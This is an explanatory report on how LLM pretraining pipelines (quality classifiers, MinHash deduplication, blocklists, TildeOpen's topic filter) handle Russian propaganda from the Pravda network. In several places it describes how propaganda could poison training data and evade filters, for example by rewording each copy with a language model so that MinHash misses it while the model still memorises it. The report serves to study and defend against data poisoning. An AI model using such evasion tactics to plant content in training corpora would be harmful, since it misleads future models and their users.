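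A language model also rewrote the low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter while keeping the information. This turned 403 billion tokens of poor text into 336 billion tokens of cleaner text. If a clumsy propaganda article is among those pages, the rewriting fixes the faults that made it score badly and is supposed to leave its claims unchanged. From high-scoring pages, the model produced summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs, so one page can enter the corpus in several forms.

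For Dolma 3, the corpus for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) sorted web text into 24 topics. They gave each topic its own curve, which sets how many times a page appears in training based on its quality rank, instead of using a single cut-off. Their example curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. A political article is thus ranked mainly against other political articles and doesn't have to look as educational as a chemistry lesson. However, after running experiments, the builders gave science and software much more than their natural share of the text.

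### Why a high score says little about truth

The classifiers behind GPT-3, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC score only the words on a page, and keeping out particular publishers is left to blocklists.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's quality filter gives higher scores to factually reliable news. They rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on about 9,900 articles from outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. They found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. With that many articles, a large difference would almost certainly have shown up.

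The filter did respond to subject and style. In opinion pieces from US high school newspapers, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Each doubling in length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The filter therefore scored long, impersonal articles about politics highest, and much of what state news agencies publish fits that description.

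This test covers only a copy of the 2020 filter. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters were trained on different examples and might separate reliable from unreliable outlets a little better. Llama 3 could have given some obviously false pages lower scores when it rated the examples for FineWeb-Edu. But the small model that does the filtering can learn only patterns that recur across hundreds of thousands of scores, and it is unlikely to learn from them whether a particular claim about a war is true.

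*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier filtering improves models mainly by removing text that resembles the bulk of poor web pages, and that the text it keeps is not especially close to the good examples. A classifier that works this way is good at removing junk but has no particular tendency to remove a well-written falsehood.

Li and colleagues also tried a filter that comes closer to measuring a publisher's standing. They kept the top 20% of pages by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. Models trained on those pages did slightly worse than models trained without the extra filter (26.1 against 27.5 on the core tests). PageRank measures popularity rather than honesty, so the result doesn't show that selecting trustworthy publishers would fail. It helps explain why developers who judge filters by benchmark scores have preferred to filter on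 wording.

### Three test pages

The three imagined pages below are used to estimate how different kinds of propaganda would fare under the published rules. Experiments that plant text and follow it through a pipeline are better evidence than these estimates.

A 600-word article about a Russian advance, machine-translated from TASS into good English, would pass every fixed rule in the table. An occasional mistranslated surname wouldn't affect any of the counts. GPT-3's filter would probably have scored the article highly. FineWeb-Edu would probably drop it because a battlefield report has little to teach a schoolchild, and DCLM probably would too because it doesn't read like an answer to a question. Nemotron-CC would most likely keep it at a middle quality level. Dolma 3 would keep it if it ranked above the weakest political pages. The same report in Slovak would not go through the DCLM,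 FineWeb-Edu or Nemotron-CC classifiers, which select English text. It would probably get into a corpus that relied on fixed rules for Slovak.

If the extraction software correctly strips the site's menus from a page containing a two-line Telegram repost, perhaps 30 words remain and the page fails the 50-word minimum. If the software leaves the menus in, the page may be long enough, but most of its lines will be short and lack punctuation, which FineWeb's extra rules penalise. A classifier would also score the page near the bottom. The page is most likely to pass if the software picks up full sentences from previews of other articles on it. This is the one case where the sceptical argument largely holds, but it covers only very short posts, since three ordinary sentences can easily exceed 50 words.

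Suppose an encyclopedia-style essay falsely assumes that US laboratories in Ukraine made biological weapons, then explains which treaties this broke, with headings, dates and definitions. It would easily pass the fixed rules. GPT-3's filter, which learned from Wikipedia, would probably have kept it. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM might well keep it, since it explains treaties and defines its terms. One high rank out of three would put it in Nemotron-CC's top level, and Dolma 3 could show it to the model several times. The style itself helps. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that changing only the presentation of pages lifted roughly 5% to 7% of them over the threshold, depending on the classifier.

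The Pravda network mostly publishes pages like the first two. The third is closer to what the Social Design Agency was planning for its Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks. So the filters are probably weakest against operators who put the most work into their text.

### How much strict filtering helps

Even so, classifiers probably reduce the amount of propaganda in a corpus without having to detect it, because they discard so much news of every kind. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) compared the web domains in filtered and unfiltered text. In the unfiltered sample, Wikipedia was the largest source, followed by general sites such as the Guardian, the New York Times and the Washington Post. FineWeb-Edu had much less from the general sites and more from Britannica, Phys.org and the US government's biomedical library. DCLM's selection leaned towards question-and-answer sites such as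 Stack Exchange and Reddit.

Pages that copy news reports and Telegram posts would probably do worse than the average web page in such a selection. Even if they did as well, DCLM's process would keep only about one token in sixty. For a developer who trains only on text selected this way, the second premise of the sceptical argument is roughly right for most of what the Pravda network publishes.

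Relying on quality filters to remove propaganda has two problems. First, the filters discard reliable reporting too. If a filter drops 95% of both, propaganda makes up the same fraction of the remaining news as before. Second, some filters favour political text. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu favours a cluster of pages on history, culture and politics, and Wettig and colleagues found that both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM increase the share of political and historical text and of encyclopedia-like articles. This raises the share of political explainers, including slanted ones, and probably lowers the share of daily news.

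The other problem is that some developers now question strict filtering. Nemotron-CC keeps low-scoring text because long training runs need more data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested much looser filters than usual and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. If looser filters barely lower benchmark scores, developers who are short of text have a reason to use them, which would weaken any protection against propaganda that came from discarding most of the web.

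### An audit of "Pravda" pages

*The Digital Poisoners*, an audit by Nicolo Brandizzi, suggests that quality filters may even favour propaganda. Brandizzi, who had worked on the multilingual language model Teuken, compiled 306 domains using lists from DFRLab and a report by the security company Recorded Future. Brandizzi then searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for pages from those domains, leaving out English for lack of computing power. The search found 3,783 matches in 2013, 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024. The matching text from all years totalled 75 gigabytes. Ukrainian accounted for 34.1% of the matches, Slovak for 33.6%, Portuguese for 9.4%, German for 6.8% and Czech for 5.4%.

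Brandizzi then searched NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus for the same domains and found 6,920 matches in the part labelled low-quality (2 per million documents) and 21,998 in the part labelled high-quality (30 per million). Brandizzi takes this as a sign that even sophisticated filters may struggle to identify subtle propaganda.

The Common Crawl count almost certainly overstates the Pravda network's presence. *Pravda* is also the name of a long-established Slovak daily, and *Ukrainska Pravda* is one of Ukraine's best-known news sites. Their two languages make up two thirds of the matches, while Spanish and French, the languages of some of the network's largest editions, are not among the top five. Many matches also seem too early. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* dates the network's targeting of Ukrainian and Western audiences to 2022, and the first sites under the "pravda" name appeared in 2023,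 yet Brandizzi found almost 880,000 matches for 2020. The network's older local portals could account for some of the early pages, but not the Slovak ones, because those portals served places in Russia and Ukraine.

Brandizzi's list is also long, with twice as many domains as the roughly 150 that NewsGuard counted in the network, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Brandizzi's post doesn't include the list, so the presence of legitimate newspapers on it is an inference, though a strong one.

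Brandizzi acknowledges in a footnote that not everything on these domains is propaganda, and classes only about 2.68% of the matches as "hardcore propaganda". If that rate held for 2024, the count would be about 53,000 documents, not nearly two million. Even this figure is uncertain. Brandizzi measured how close each page was to phrases such as "NATO aggression" and "Nazi regime in Kyiv" using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. This method can count articles that debunk the phrases and miss subtle propaganda that avoids them.

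The post also wrongly describes a fivefold increase since 2013. Its own figures show a 520-fold increase since then and a little more than a doubling since 2020. Neither figure is adjusted for how much text Common Crawl collected each year.

The two halves of the audit can't be combined into a survival rate, because Brandizzi's Common Crawl search excluded English and Nemotron-CC contains only English. Nemotron-CC's latest snapshot is from mid-2024. As late as November 2024, DFRLab found only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in all of Common Crawl, so that site can account for only a tiny part of the 28,918 Nemotron matches. Other English pages from the network may account for some, but English editions of unrelated "Pravda" outlets are a more likely source of most.

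It is also unclear which of NVIDIA's five levels the two parts of Brandizzi's audit correspond to. The reported rates imply about 3.5 billion documents in the low-quality part and 0.7 billion in the high-quality part. In Su and colleagues' figures, the lowest level has fewer tokens than the highest, so either its documents are very short or the audit's low-quality part includes more than that level.

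The contrast between the two parts is still informative, because Brandizzi used the same list of sites for both. Pages from these sites were roughly fifteen times as common in the text labelled high-quality as in the other part, so NVIDIA's classifiers evidently did not score them low. Classifiers that reward clear prose would be expected to favour these pages if most came from real newspapers, but a good number may have come from propaganda outlets that also benefited from writing clearly. The audit doesn't establish which is the case. It supports the view that a high quality score doesn't guarantee a trustworthy source, but it doesn't show that the Pravda network's own articles score well.

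## What duplicate removal removes

The Pravda network publishes almost nothing but copies, so duplicate removal should affect it more than any other cleaning step. Within one language, it mostly does. When several sites carry the same article with little other text around it, the standard methods remove all but one copy. But they keep that copy by design, and they miss translations and lightly reworded text. Some corpora even repeat a text in training because it had many copies on the web. Duplicate removal also removes extra copies of news-agency reports, so it may barely change the balance between a false story and the reporting that contradicts it.

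### Five kinds of repetition

| Kind | Example | Method that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A TASS article that the crawler archived twice | Hashing |
| Near-duplicate | The same article under a different headline and footer | MinHash |
| Repeated passage | A Telegram post quoted in two otherwise different articles | Suffix array |
| Translation | The same article in French and in Slovak | None of the standard methods |
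| Same claim in new words | Two separately written articles about US laboratories in Ukraine | Embeddings, in principle |

Hashing turns a document into a short fingerprint. Identical texts get the same fingerprint, but changing one comma produces a different one, so hashing finds only exact copies. MinHash matches texts despite small differences. *FOLD* (2026), which proposes a faster way to find near-duplicates in growing corpora, calls this type of matching the dominant technique for cleaning text collections.

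A suffix array lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Passages that occur twice end up next to each other, even if the documents around them have nothing else in common. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that runs MinHash, then uses a suffix array to find identical passages of 50 tokens or more. Its builders tried cutting these passages out, leaving them in place without training on them, and dropping any document that contained too many of them. DCLM instead uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen. Li and colleagues point out that it defines duplicates differently from MinHash.

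Comparing embeddings could, in principle, find the same claim in different words. *D4* (2023) uses one such method, SemDeDup. It cites an earlier test in which SemDeDup and strict MinHash performed about equally well, and infers that the two methods remove similar text. Equal performance is weak evidence for that, and no evidence that SemDeDup removes many rewordings. A looser setting would catch more rewordings, but it would also start to treat separate reports of one event as duplicates, including reports that contradict each other, because an article and its rebuttal share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

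### How MinHash works

MinHash treats a document as the set of all its five-word sequences. A seven-word sentence contains three. The overlap *s* between documents A and B is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Nobody can compute this for every pair of pages, because a snapshot of two billion pages contains about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs. MinHash gets around the problem by comparing short fingerprints. With the settings that Penedo and colleagues chose for FineWeb, it works like this:

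1. A hash function gives each five-word sequence a number that is effectively random but always the same for that sequence.
2. The software keeps only the lowest number in each document.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, so each document ends up with 112 numbers.
4. It divides these into 14 groups of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
5. It joins matching documents into clusters. If A and B both match C, all three form one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other.
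6. It keeps one document from each cluster at random and deletes the rest.

For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same lowest number is exactly *s*. The lowest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, and the documents agree only if it belongs to a shared one. All eight numbers in a group therefore agree with probability s⁸, and all 14 groups fail to agree with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. That gives

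P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

RefinedWeb's builders used 450 groups of 20, which makes the cut-off sharper but needs 9,000 hash functions:

| Overlap | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

### A Telegram post on two sites

Suppose two sites republish the same 200-word Telegram post, which contains 196 five-word sequences. The extracted text of each page also includes 50 words that the other page lacks, such as a headline, a source line and teasers for other stories. Each page then has 246 sequences, and the two share 196 of 296 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.66. With FineWeb's settings, deduplication matches pages with that overlap about 41% of the time.

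Further copies create more chances to match, since clustering can connect two pages through a third, but some copies stay separate however many there are. A page can match another only if all eight lowest numbers in some group come from the post and none come from the page's own text. With 50 words of its own text, a page fails this condition in every group about 8% of the time, since (1 − (196/246)⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.08. The result depends heavily on how much surrounding text gets through extraction:

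| Own words on each page | Overlap | Chance that two copies match | Share of copies that can never match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 97% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.66 | 41% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 5% | 59% |

Good extraction software strips out most menus and teasers, so most full-length Pravda articles are probably close to the top row. Short posts are harder to match. If each page adds 50 words of its own to a 60-word post, the overlap drops to 0.36 and the chance of a match is below 1%.

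Surrounding text can also cause false matches. Two unrelated 60-word posts on a site that share 200 words of leftover menu text have an overlap of 0.62, and FineWeb's settings would treat them as duplicates 27% of the time. If a site has thousands of such posts, clustering could link most of them into one group and delete all but one post in it. Poor text extraction can therefore help propaganda copied across sites escape removal, while causing distinct short posts on a single site to be deleted.

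### One article in 47 languages

MinHash would not match a translation to its original, because the two share almost no five-word sequences. It usually doesn't compare them anyway. *FineWeb2*, for example, runs MinHash separately for each language.

The Pravda network has 88 websites in 47 languages, an average of fewer than two sites per language. If a story appeared on all 88, duplicate removal that worked perfectly within each language would delete 41 copies and keep 47, one per language. Whether or not its operators intended this, the network does most of its copying across languages, and duplicate removal doesn't detect translated copies.

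Forty-seven is an upper limit. If the crawler has a 3% chance of capturing each page, as estimated for the English-language site, it would archive only two or three of the 88. English-only corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma 3 would also exclude nearly all the translations before deduplication. Translation matters most for multilingual corpora and for languages with little other text on the subject.

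Deduplication within a language leaves one copy of a text, so the model still sees it. Removing repeated passages with a suffix array is a partial exception. The builders of Dolma 3 say they keep at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, but that earlier methods of this kind did not. An earlier pipeline could therefore delete every copy of a widely quoted passage, whether it came from propaganda or from Reuters.

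### How far builders search for copies

Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all 96 of FineWeb's snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This deleted as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. Models trained on the remaining text scored hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in.

To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the procedure had kept from a 2013 snapshot, and another on 171 billion tokens that it had deleted, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The deleted text produced the better model. The kept text had more advertising, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years, so newer snapshots contain them too, while much of what appears only once is junk.

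FineWeb removes duplicates within each snapshot separately because this left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from deleting clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that collapsing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried less aggressive ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, but each lowered scores.

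An article can therefore appear in FineWeb once for every snapshot that captured it. If the crawler captures five English copies of a Pravda story in one snapshot, FineWeb keeps about one, but it can keep all five if they come from different snapshots. Any count of state media articles in FineWeb depends on whether it includes these repeats.

Deduplication for Dolma 3 searched more widely, in three stages. It began with 38.7 billion documents from 104 snapshots. Hashing removed exact copies across the whole collection and left 12.8 billion. MinHash reduced this to 9.8 billion, with an extra check of the actual overlap within each cluster to exclude false matches. Finally, a suffix array found passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, that occurred more than once. Cutting these removed another 14% of the text.

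Only the exact stage searches the entire corpus. For MinHash, the builders split the documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately. If the split was random, two near-duplicates had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. Out of 40 slightly different English versions of a story, about 23 would remain even if MinHash made no mistakes within each part (32 × (1 − (31/32)⁴⁰) ≈ 23). The suffix-array stage would trim some of these, but it also works on separate parts of the corpus.

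Dolma 3 keeps the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-duplicates. This tends to favour aggregators, because they publish after the original source and because newspapers that now bar Common Crawl's crawler have no recent captures. The training text is nearly the same whichever copy is kept, but its web address differs. Anyone who counts propaganda by domain in the finished corpus may therefore attribute a TASS report to a Pravda site, or the reverse.

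DCLM was also deduplicated in separate parts. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that it still contains many exact and near-duplicates as a result. Zyphra, which made the Zyda-2 dataset, found that DCLM contains about a million near-copies of one template page about whether a given website is safe or a scam. The page has no political content, but it is the sort of mass-produced text that duplicate removal is supposed to catch, and its near-copies passed every cleaning step of a leading corpus.

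### When copies count in a text's favour

Some corpus builders treat the number of copies as a sign of a document's value. In *TxT360*, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates across 99 snapshots and 14 other sources, then repeated some documents to bring the corpus to more than 15 trillion tokens. According to *FineWeb2*, a document that originally had two to five copies appears three times in the corpus, one with up to 100 copies appears five times, one with up to 1,000 eight times, and one with more than 1,000 ten times.

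Under this scheme, publishing more copies of a text makes it appear more often in training, but with steeply diminishing returns. A text with 40 captured copies appears five times, and one with 2,000 appears only ten times. Translations and copies that the crawler misses don't count, so the Pravda network is badly set up to exploit this. A network with hundreds of well-linked sites in one language would do better. The count also includes repeated captures of the same page, which favours sites that have stayed online for years.

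*FineWeb2* criticises these weights for favouring the most-copied documents, which it found to be of lower quality. Its own scheme, called rehydration, groups documents by number of copies and weights each group by how often its documents fail the fixed rules. The group with the lowest failure rate gets a weight of 10, groups with above-average failure rates get 1, and the rest fall in between. In French, documents without copies and the most-copied 0.1% both failed more often than average, so the highest weights went to documents with an intermediate number of copies.

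With rehydration, publishing a huge number of copies of an article no longer makes it appear more often in the training data, but publishing a moderate number still can. A propaganda article could appear ten times because other documents with a similar number of copies tended to pass the filters. The number of copies that leads to the most repetition varies with the size of the corpus and is probably lower in small languages, where a handful of sites might be enough to reach it.

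The builders have good reason to pay attention to copies. Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from DCLM. Models trained on one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates averaged 45.8 on 22 tasks, compared with 41.7 for models trained on a random sample taken after removing all duplicates. DCLM had already gone through strict quality filters, which would have removed much of the heavily copied junk, and this may explain why the result seems to conflict with that of *FineWeb2*. People also tend to reprint and quote text they find useful.

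The best selection method in that part of the study, which scored 46.1, ranked each document by the worse of its classifier score and its number of copies. Propaganda would benefit from this ranking only if it were both widely copied and well written. Dolma 3's builders also consider the number of copies a weak sign of quality, but they discard it and repeat pages according to classifier score, so a publisher gains nothing by copying.

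### Reprinted news collapses too

News agencies sell the same report to many newspapers, so reliable news also contains many duplicates. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing exact repeats, reports that Lee and colleagues (2022) found duplication of 18.6% in RealNews, a collection of news articles, and 6.7% in C4, a general web corpus. Duplicate removal therefore takes a larger share of news than of the web as a whole.

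The effect on propaganda's share depends on how many separately worded articles contradict it. Suppose a corpus contains 40 copies of a false story in one language, and that duplicate removal works perfectly:

| Reliable coverage | Propaganda's share before | Propaganda's share after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reprints of one agency report | 17% | 50% |
| 40 reprints of one agency report | 50% | 50% |
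| 20 separately written reports | 67% | 5% |

Duplicate removal is a strong defence against mass-published propaganda when many newsrooms have done their own reporting on a subject. It does little when the only reliable account is a single agency report, and it can even raise propaganda's share of the training data. It is therefore weakest on thinly covered subjects, even though it matters most there.

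Duplicate removal misses some partial copies, which probably helps reliable news because newspapers often shorten agency reports. If one newspaper prints a 600-word report in full and another prints only the first 300 words, the overlap is about 0.5, and FineWeb's settings would match them only 5% of the time. Software that copies whole articles produces closer matches, so the Pravda network should lose a larger share of its copies than newspapers do. Translation helps the network, since a network that publishes in 47 languages will reach some in which nobody has published a rebuttal.

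### Near-duplicates that stay in

Models memorise a text more when it is repeated in their training data. *Merlin* reports that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold in experiments by Lee and colleagues. It also cites a 2022 result by Carlini and colleagues that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. On that pattern, going from 100 copies to 10 reduces memorisation by about as much as going from 10 to one, so duplicate removal is worthwhile even if it misses some copies.

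It would be worth less if near-duplicates that get past the matching reinforce one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this with 100 made-up sequences of 100 tokens each. They inserted ten versions of each sequence into a different public-domain book and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They then measured how well the model's predictions distinguished the inserted sequences from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

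| What the book contained | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each altered one | 0.68 |

Versions with four tokens replaced kept about 90% of the gain from repetition. Spreading the four changes evenly was enough to evade methods that look for identical 50-token passages. Near-duplicates also occur without anyone planting them. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined in The Pile, a widely used training corpus, also had at least one version that differed by four tokens or fewer.

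This was a small model, and fine-tuning on 100 books is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (*Nature Communications*, January 2026) later reported the same effect in major language models. Shilov and de Montjoye find that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), versions with 10% of their text changed keep 60% to 80% of the effect, and versions with half their text changed still contribute to memorisation.

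Replacing one word in ten at random leaves about 59% of the five-word sequences intact (0.9⁵). The overlap with the original is then 0.42, and the chance of a match under FineWeb's method is about 1%. With one cheap pass through a language model, an operator could therefore avoid nearly all duplicate removal of this kind and keep most of the benefit of repetition. Duplicates could also escape removal by accident when different software translates the same Russian article into English twice.

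Shilov and de Montjoye also found that memorisation depends mainly on shared wording and less on shared meaning. Training on entirely rewritten versions of an article would thus do little to help a model recite any one of them. Rewriting could still help a propagandist, who wants the model to repeat a claim rather than recite an article. These experiments measured whether models remember strings of text, so they can't show whether a hundred differently worded articles would make a model more likely to state the claim as fact.

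Near-duplicates affect how to interpret tests of what a model was trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a text as part of the training data if a near-duplicate of it was there, because the model was still trained on the content. By that standard, deleting 39 of 40 copies of an article doesn't remove the article from the training data. Similarly, when Llama completed the RT article on biological laboratories, it could have learned the wording from several slightly different reposts without being trained on RT's own page.

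## Blocking and weighting sources

Deduplication misses translated articles because their wording differs, but every translation the Pravda network publishes has one of the network's web addresses. A developer who blocks those addresses removes the network's own pages in all 47 languages. Few developers appear to do so, because the standard blocklists cover pornography, gambling, fraud and spam. The clearest exception is TildeOpen, a Latvian model whose makers set out to exclude Russian state propaganda but did not measure whether this changed the model.

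Developers also decide how often to use the remaining text in training. This weighting can reduce a propaganda site's share of the training data even if nobody has identified the site, but it can also increase that share.

### What standard blocklists cover

*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, calls blocklists of web addresses a common way to remove low-quality or harmful sources. Several well-known corpora use the same blocklist, which Fabrice Prigent maintains at Université Toulouse Capitole. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which used the list's adult section to filter the OSCAR corpus, says the list is usually used to control internet access in schools.

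The builders of RefinedWeb chose ten of the list's categories, with about 4.6 million domains in total:

| Category | Domains |
|---|---|
| Adult | 4,516,478 |
| Phishing and malware | 42,445 |
| Dating | 3,829 |
| Gambling (two categories) | 1,434 |
| File hosting | 909 |
| Tools for attacking websites | 421 |
| Hate and racism | 390 |
| Online chat | 244 |
| Sites with some adult content | 153 |

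Almost 99% of these domains are in the adult category, and none of the categories covers propaganda. The Toulouse list has a "fakenews" category, which held 1,085 entries in October 2024 according to Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), but RefinedWeb's builders did not select it. The list describes the category only as sites that provide fake news, so a developer who used it would rely on unstated criteria. Ettinger and colleagues explain that Dolma 3's blocklist also targets spam and adult content.

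A few mistakes on a blocklist can remove many legitimate pages. RefinedWeb's builders tested their blocklist on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). They then checked by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, but *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that they accounted for a significant part of the matched pages. Blocking every web address that contains "pravda" would similarly remove a Slovak daily and one of Ukraine's main news sites.

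Some filters remove reliable publishers for legal reasons. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a corpus whose builders applied the Toulouse list to one of their web sources. To respect European copyright law, they also dropped every site that barred Common Crawl's crawler in July 2024 or had no robots.txt file. Reputable news sites bar the crawler far more often than unreliable ones, so this rule unintentionally removes them disproportionately, including their older pages. A site like the English-language Pravda portal, whose robots.txt file directs crawlers to its articles, would pass.

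Developers have to block sources before training. DFRLab points out that a chatbot's operator can drop a domain from live search at any time, but can't remove text the model has already trained on in the same way. DFRLab considers retraining the only fix and wants developers to audit archives such as Common Crawl before they train on them. It expects smaller developers and those who release open models to do the least filtering.

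### TildeOpen's propaganda filter

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. The team, from the Latvian language technology company Tilde, took most of the training text from existing web corpora, including CulturaX and FineWeb2. They filtered it for state propaganda with a method that was, to their knowledge, new.

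They first filtered pages by web address, in every language. Their blocklists cover known sources of disinformation, Russian outlets whose content the European Union has banned since March 2022, and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. They count the Pravda network among the domains sanctioned under EU law, and describe compliance as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. However, the EU rules they cite ban broadcasting and distributing these outlets' content, and it isn't obvious that training a model counts as either. Widely used corpora contain a lot of Russian state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counts 8.26 million such pages in English FineWeb alone.

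After this step, Bergmanis and colleagues still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian content in the Russian-language text, so they added a topic filter for Russian only. They sorted the text into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted every cluster whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

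Their main argument for treating Russian differently is that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the law suppresses one side of these debates. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and a December 2022 law widened the ban on what Russia calls LGBT propaganda. Russian text on these subjects therefore tends to repeat the state's position, whatever people in Russia think. They argue that writers in the corpus's other languages can and do disagree in public.

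This is a better argument than the inflated count of 3.6 million Pravda articles for 2024 and NewsGuard's audit of chatbots, which they also cite. Neither shows what models learn in training.

The topic filter removes documents by subject, regardless of their viewpoint. It can remove a report by exiled Russian journalists along with a TASS bulletin, or a family history of the Second World War along with a speech justifying the invasion. Bergmanis and colleagues admit that they may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from public discussion on forums. The model can still learn about the war from text in its other 33 languages, but its training data will contain much less discussion of the subject in Russian. The filter can also miss propaganda. A slanted article about gas prices might end up in an economics cluster that the team kept, and a German translation of a Kremlin statement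 on an unlisted site would pass both steps.

Nobody has measured the benefit. Training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, which Bergmanis and colleagues say ruled out meaningful comparison runs. They also did not evaluate the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. They explain that most bias tests exist only in English and reflect American culture, so translating them into Latvian or Estonian would not give a valid measure.

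The Institute of the Estonian Language has built a test that is closer to what they need. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute asked 60 models 75 questions, in three languages, about 14 propaganda narratives. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The ranking can't show the effect of a data filter because the models also differ in post-training and much else. Training two small models on the same corpus, one with the propaganda filter and one without, would be a cleaner and cheaper test. The FineWeb team tested its quality rules this way.

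### What a list of addresses misses

A common objection to blocklists is that propagandists can move to new addresses. The Pravda network has already used crimea-news.com, pravda-en.com and news-pravda.com, among many others. Lists of current addresses also miss old ones, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* acknowledges this weakness in its own list of state media sites.

This objection is weaker for training data than for live search, because corpus builders work with hindsight. They can use a list compiled in 2026 to remove pages that Common Crawl archived in 2023, before anyone had exposed the network, as long as the list's maintainers keep the old addresses on it. The network's use of subdomains also makes blocking easier, because one entry for a parent domain covers all of its subdomains. CheckFirst counted 140 subdomains in use in late 2024 and early 2025.

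Propaganda copied to unlisted sites is harder to block. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected search results for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Their coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 supported the relevant narrative. A blocklist merged from four public collections of propaganda sites caught 35% of the 388, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported the narrative. It performed far better in Russian than in German or Hindi. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

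These figures don't transfer directly to training data. The pages are search results from January 2024, and about half came from queries worded as a propagandist would word them. Also, not every page that supports a narrative is propaganda. One of the misses was a commentary in the German daily *taz*, which argued that sanctions against Russia were backfiring on Europe. A columnist can reach that view independently, and nobody would expect a blocklist to remove it. The 35% therefore understates how well a list can remove propaganda outlets, though it shows how much of their message remains available elsewhere.

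The order of the cleaning steps can also determine whether any copy of a report stays in the corpus. Suppose a TASS report appears on TASS's own site, a Pravda site and a blog, and a blocklist covers the first two. If the builders apply the blocklist first, as Dolma 3's did, only the blog's copy reaches duplicate removal, and it stays in the corpus. If they remove duplicates first and happen to keep the Pravda copy, the blocklist deletes the only copy left.

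A developer could close this gap by matching text as well as addresses. MinHash could compare pages from any site with CheckFirst's collection of 15 million articles to find copies. But the network also copies ordinary news and notices from local institutions, so someone would first have to separate these from the propaganda.

Another option is to have a language model judge each page. GPT-5.4, the best model that Tonneau and colleagues tested on the English translations, found 69% of the pages that supported a narrative, and 73% of the pages it flagged did support one. That precision depends on how common such pages are, and they made up 18% of this sample. If they made up only 2%, the same error rates would make about four in five flagged pages false alarms. The smaller models often mistook discussion of a narrative for support, so a filter based on them could delete reporting that corrects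 false claims.

### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Blocking all state media would remove the BBC along with RT. State Media Monitor, the database behind *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, avoids this by grading outlets on seven levels according to their funding, ownership and editorial control. The study reduces these levels to two groups, independent (including the BBC) and controlled (including RT, China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera).

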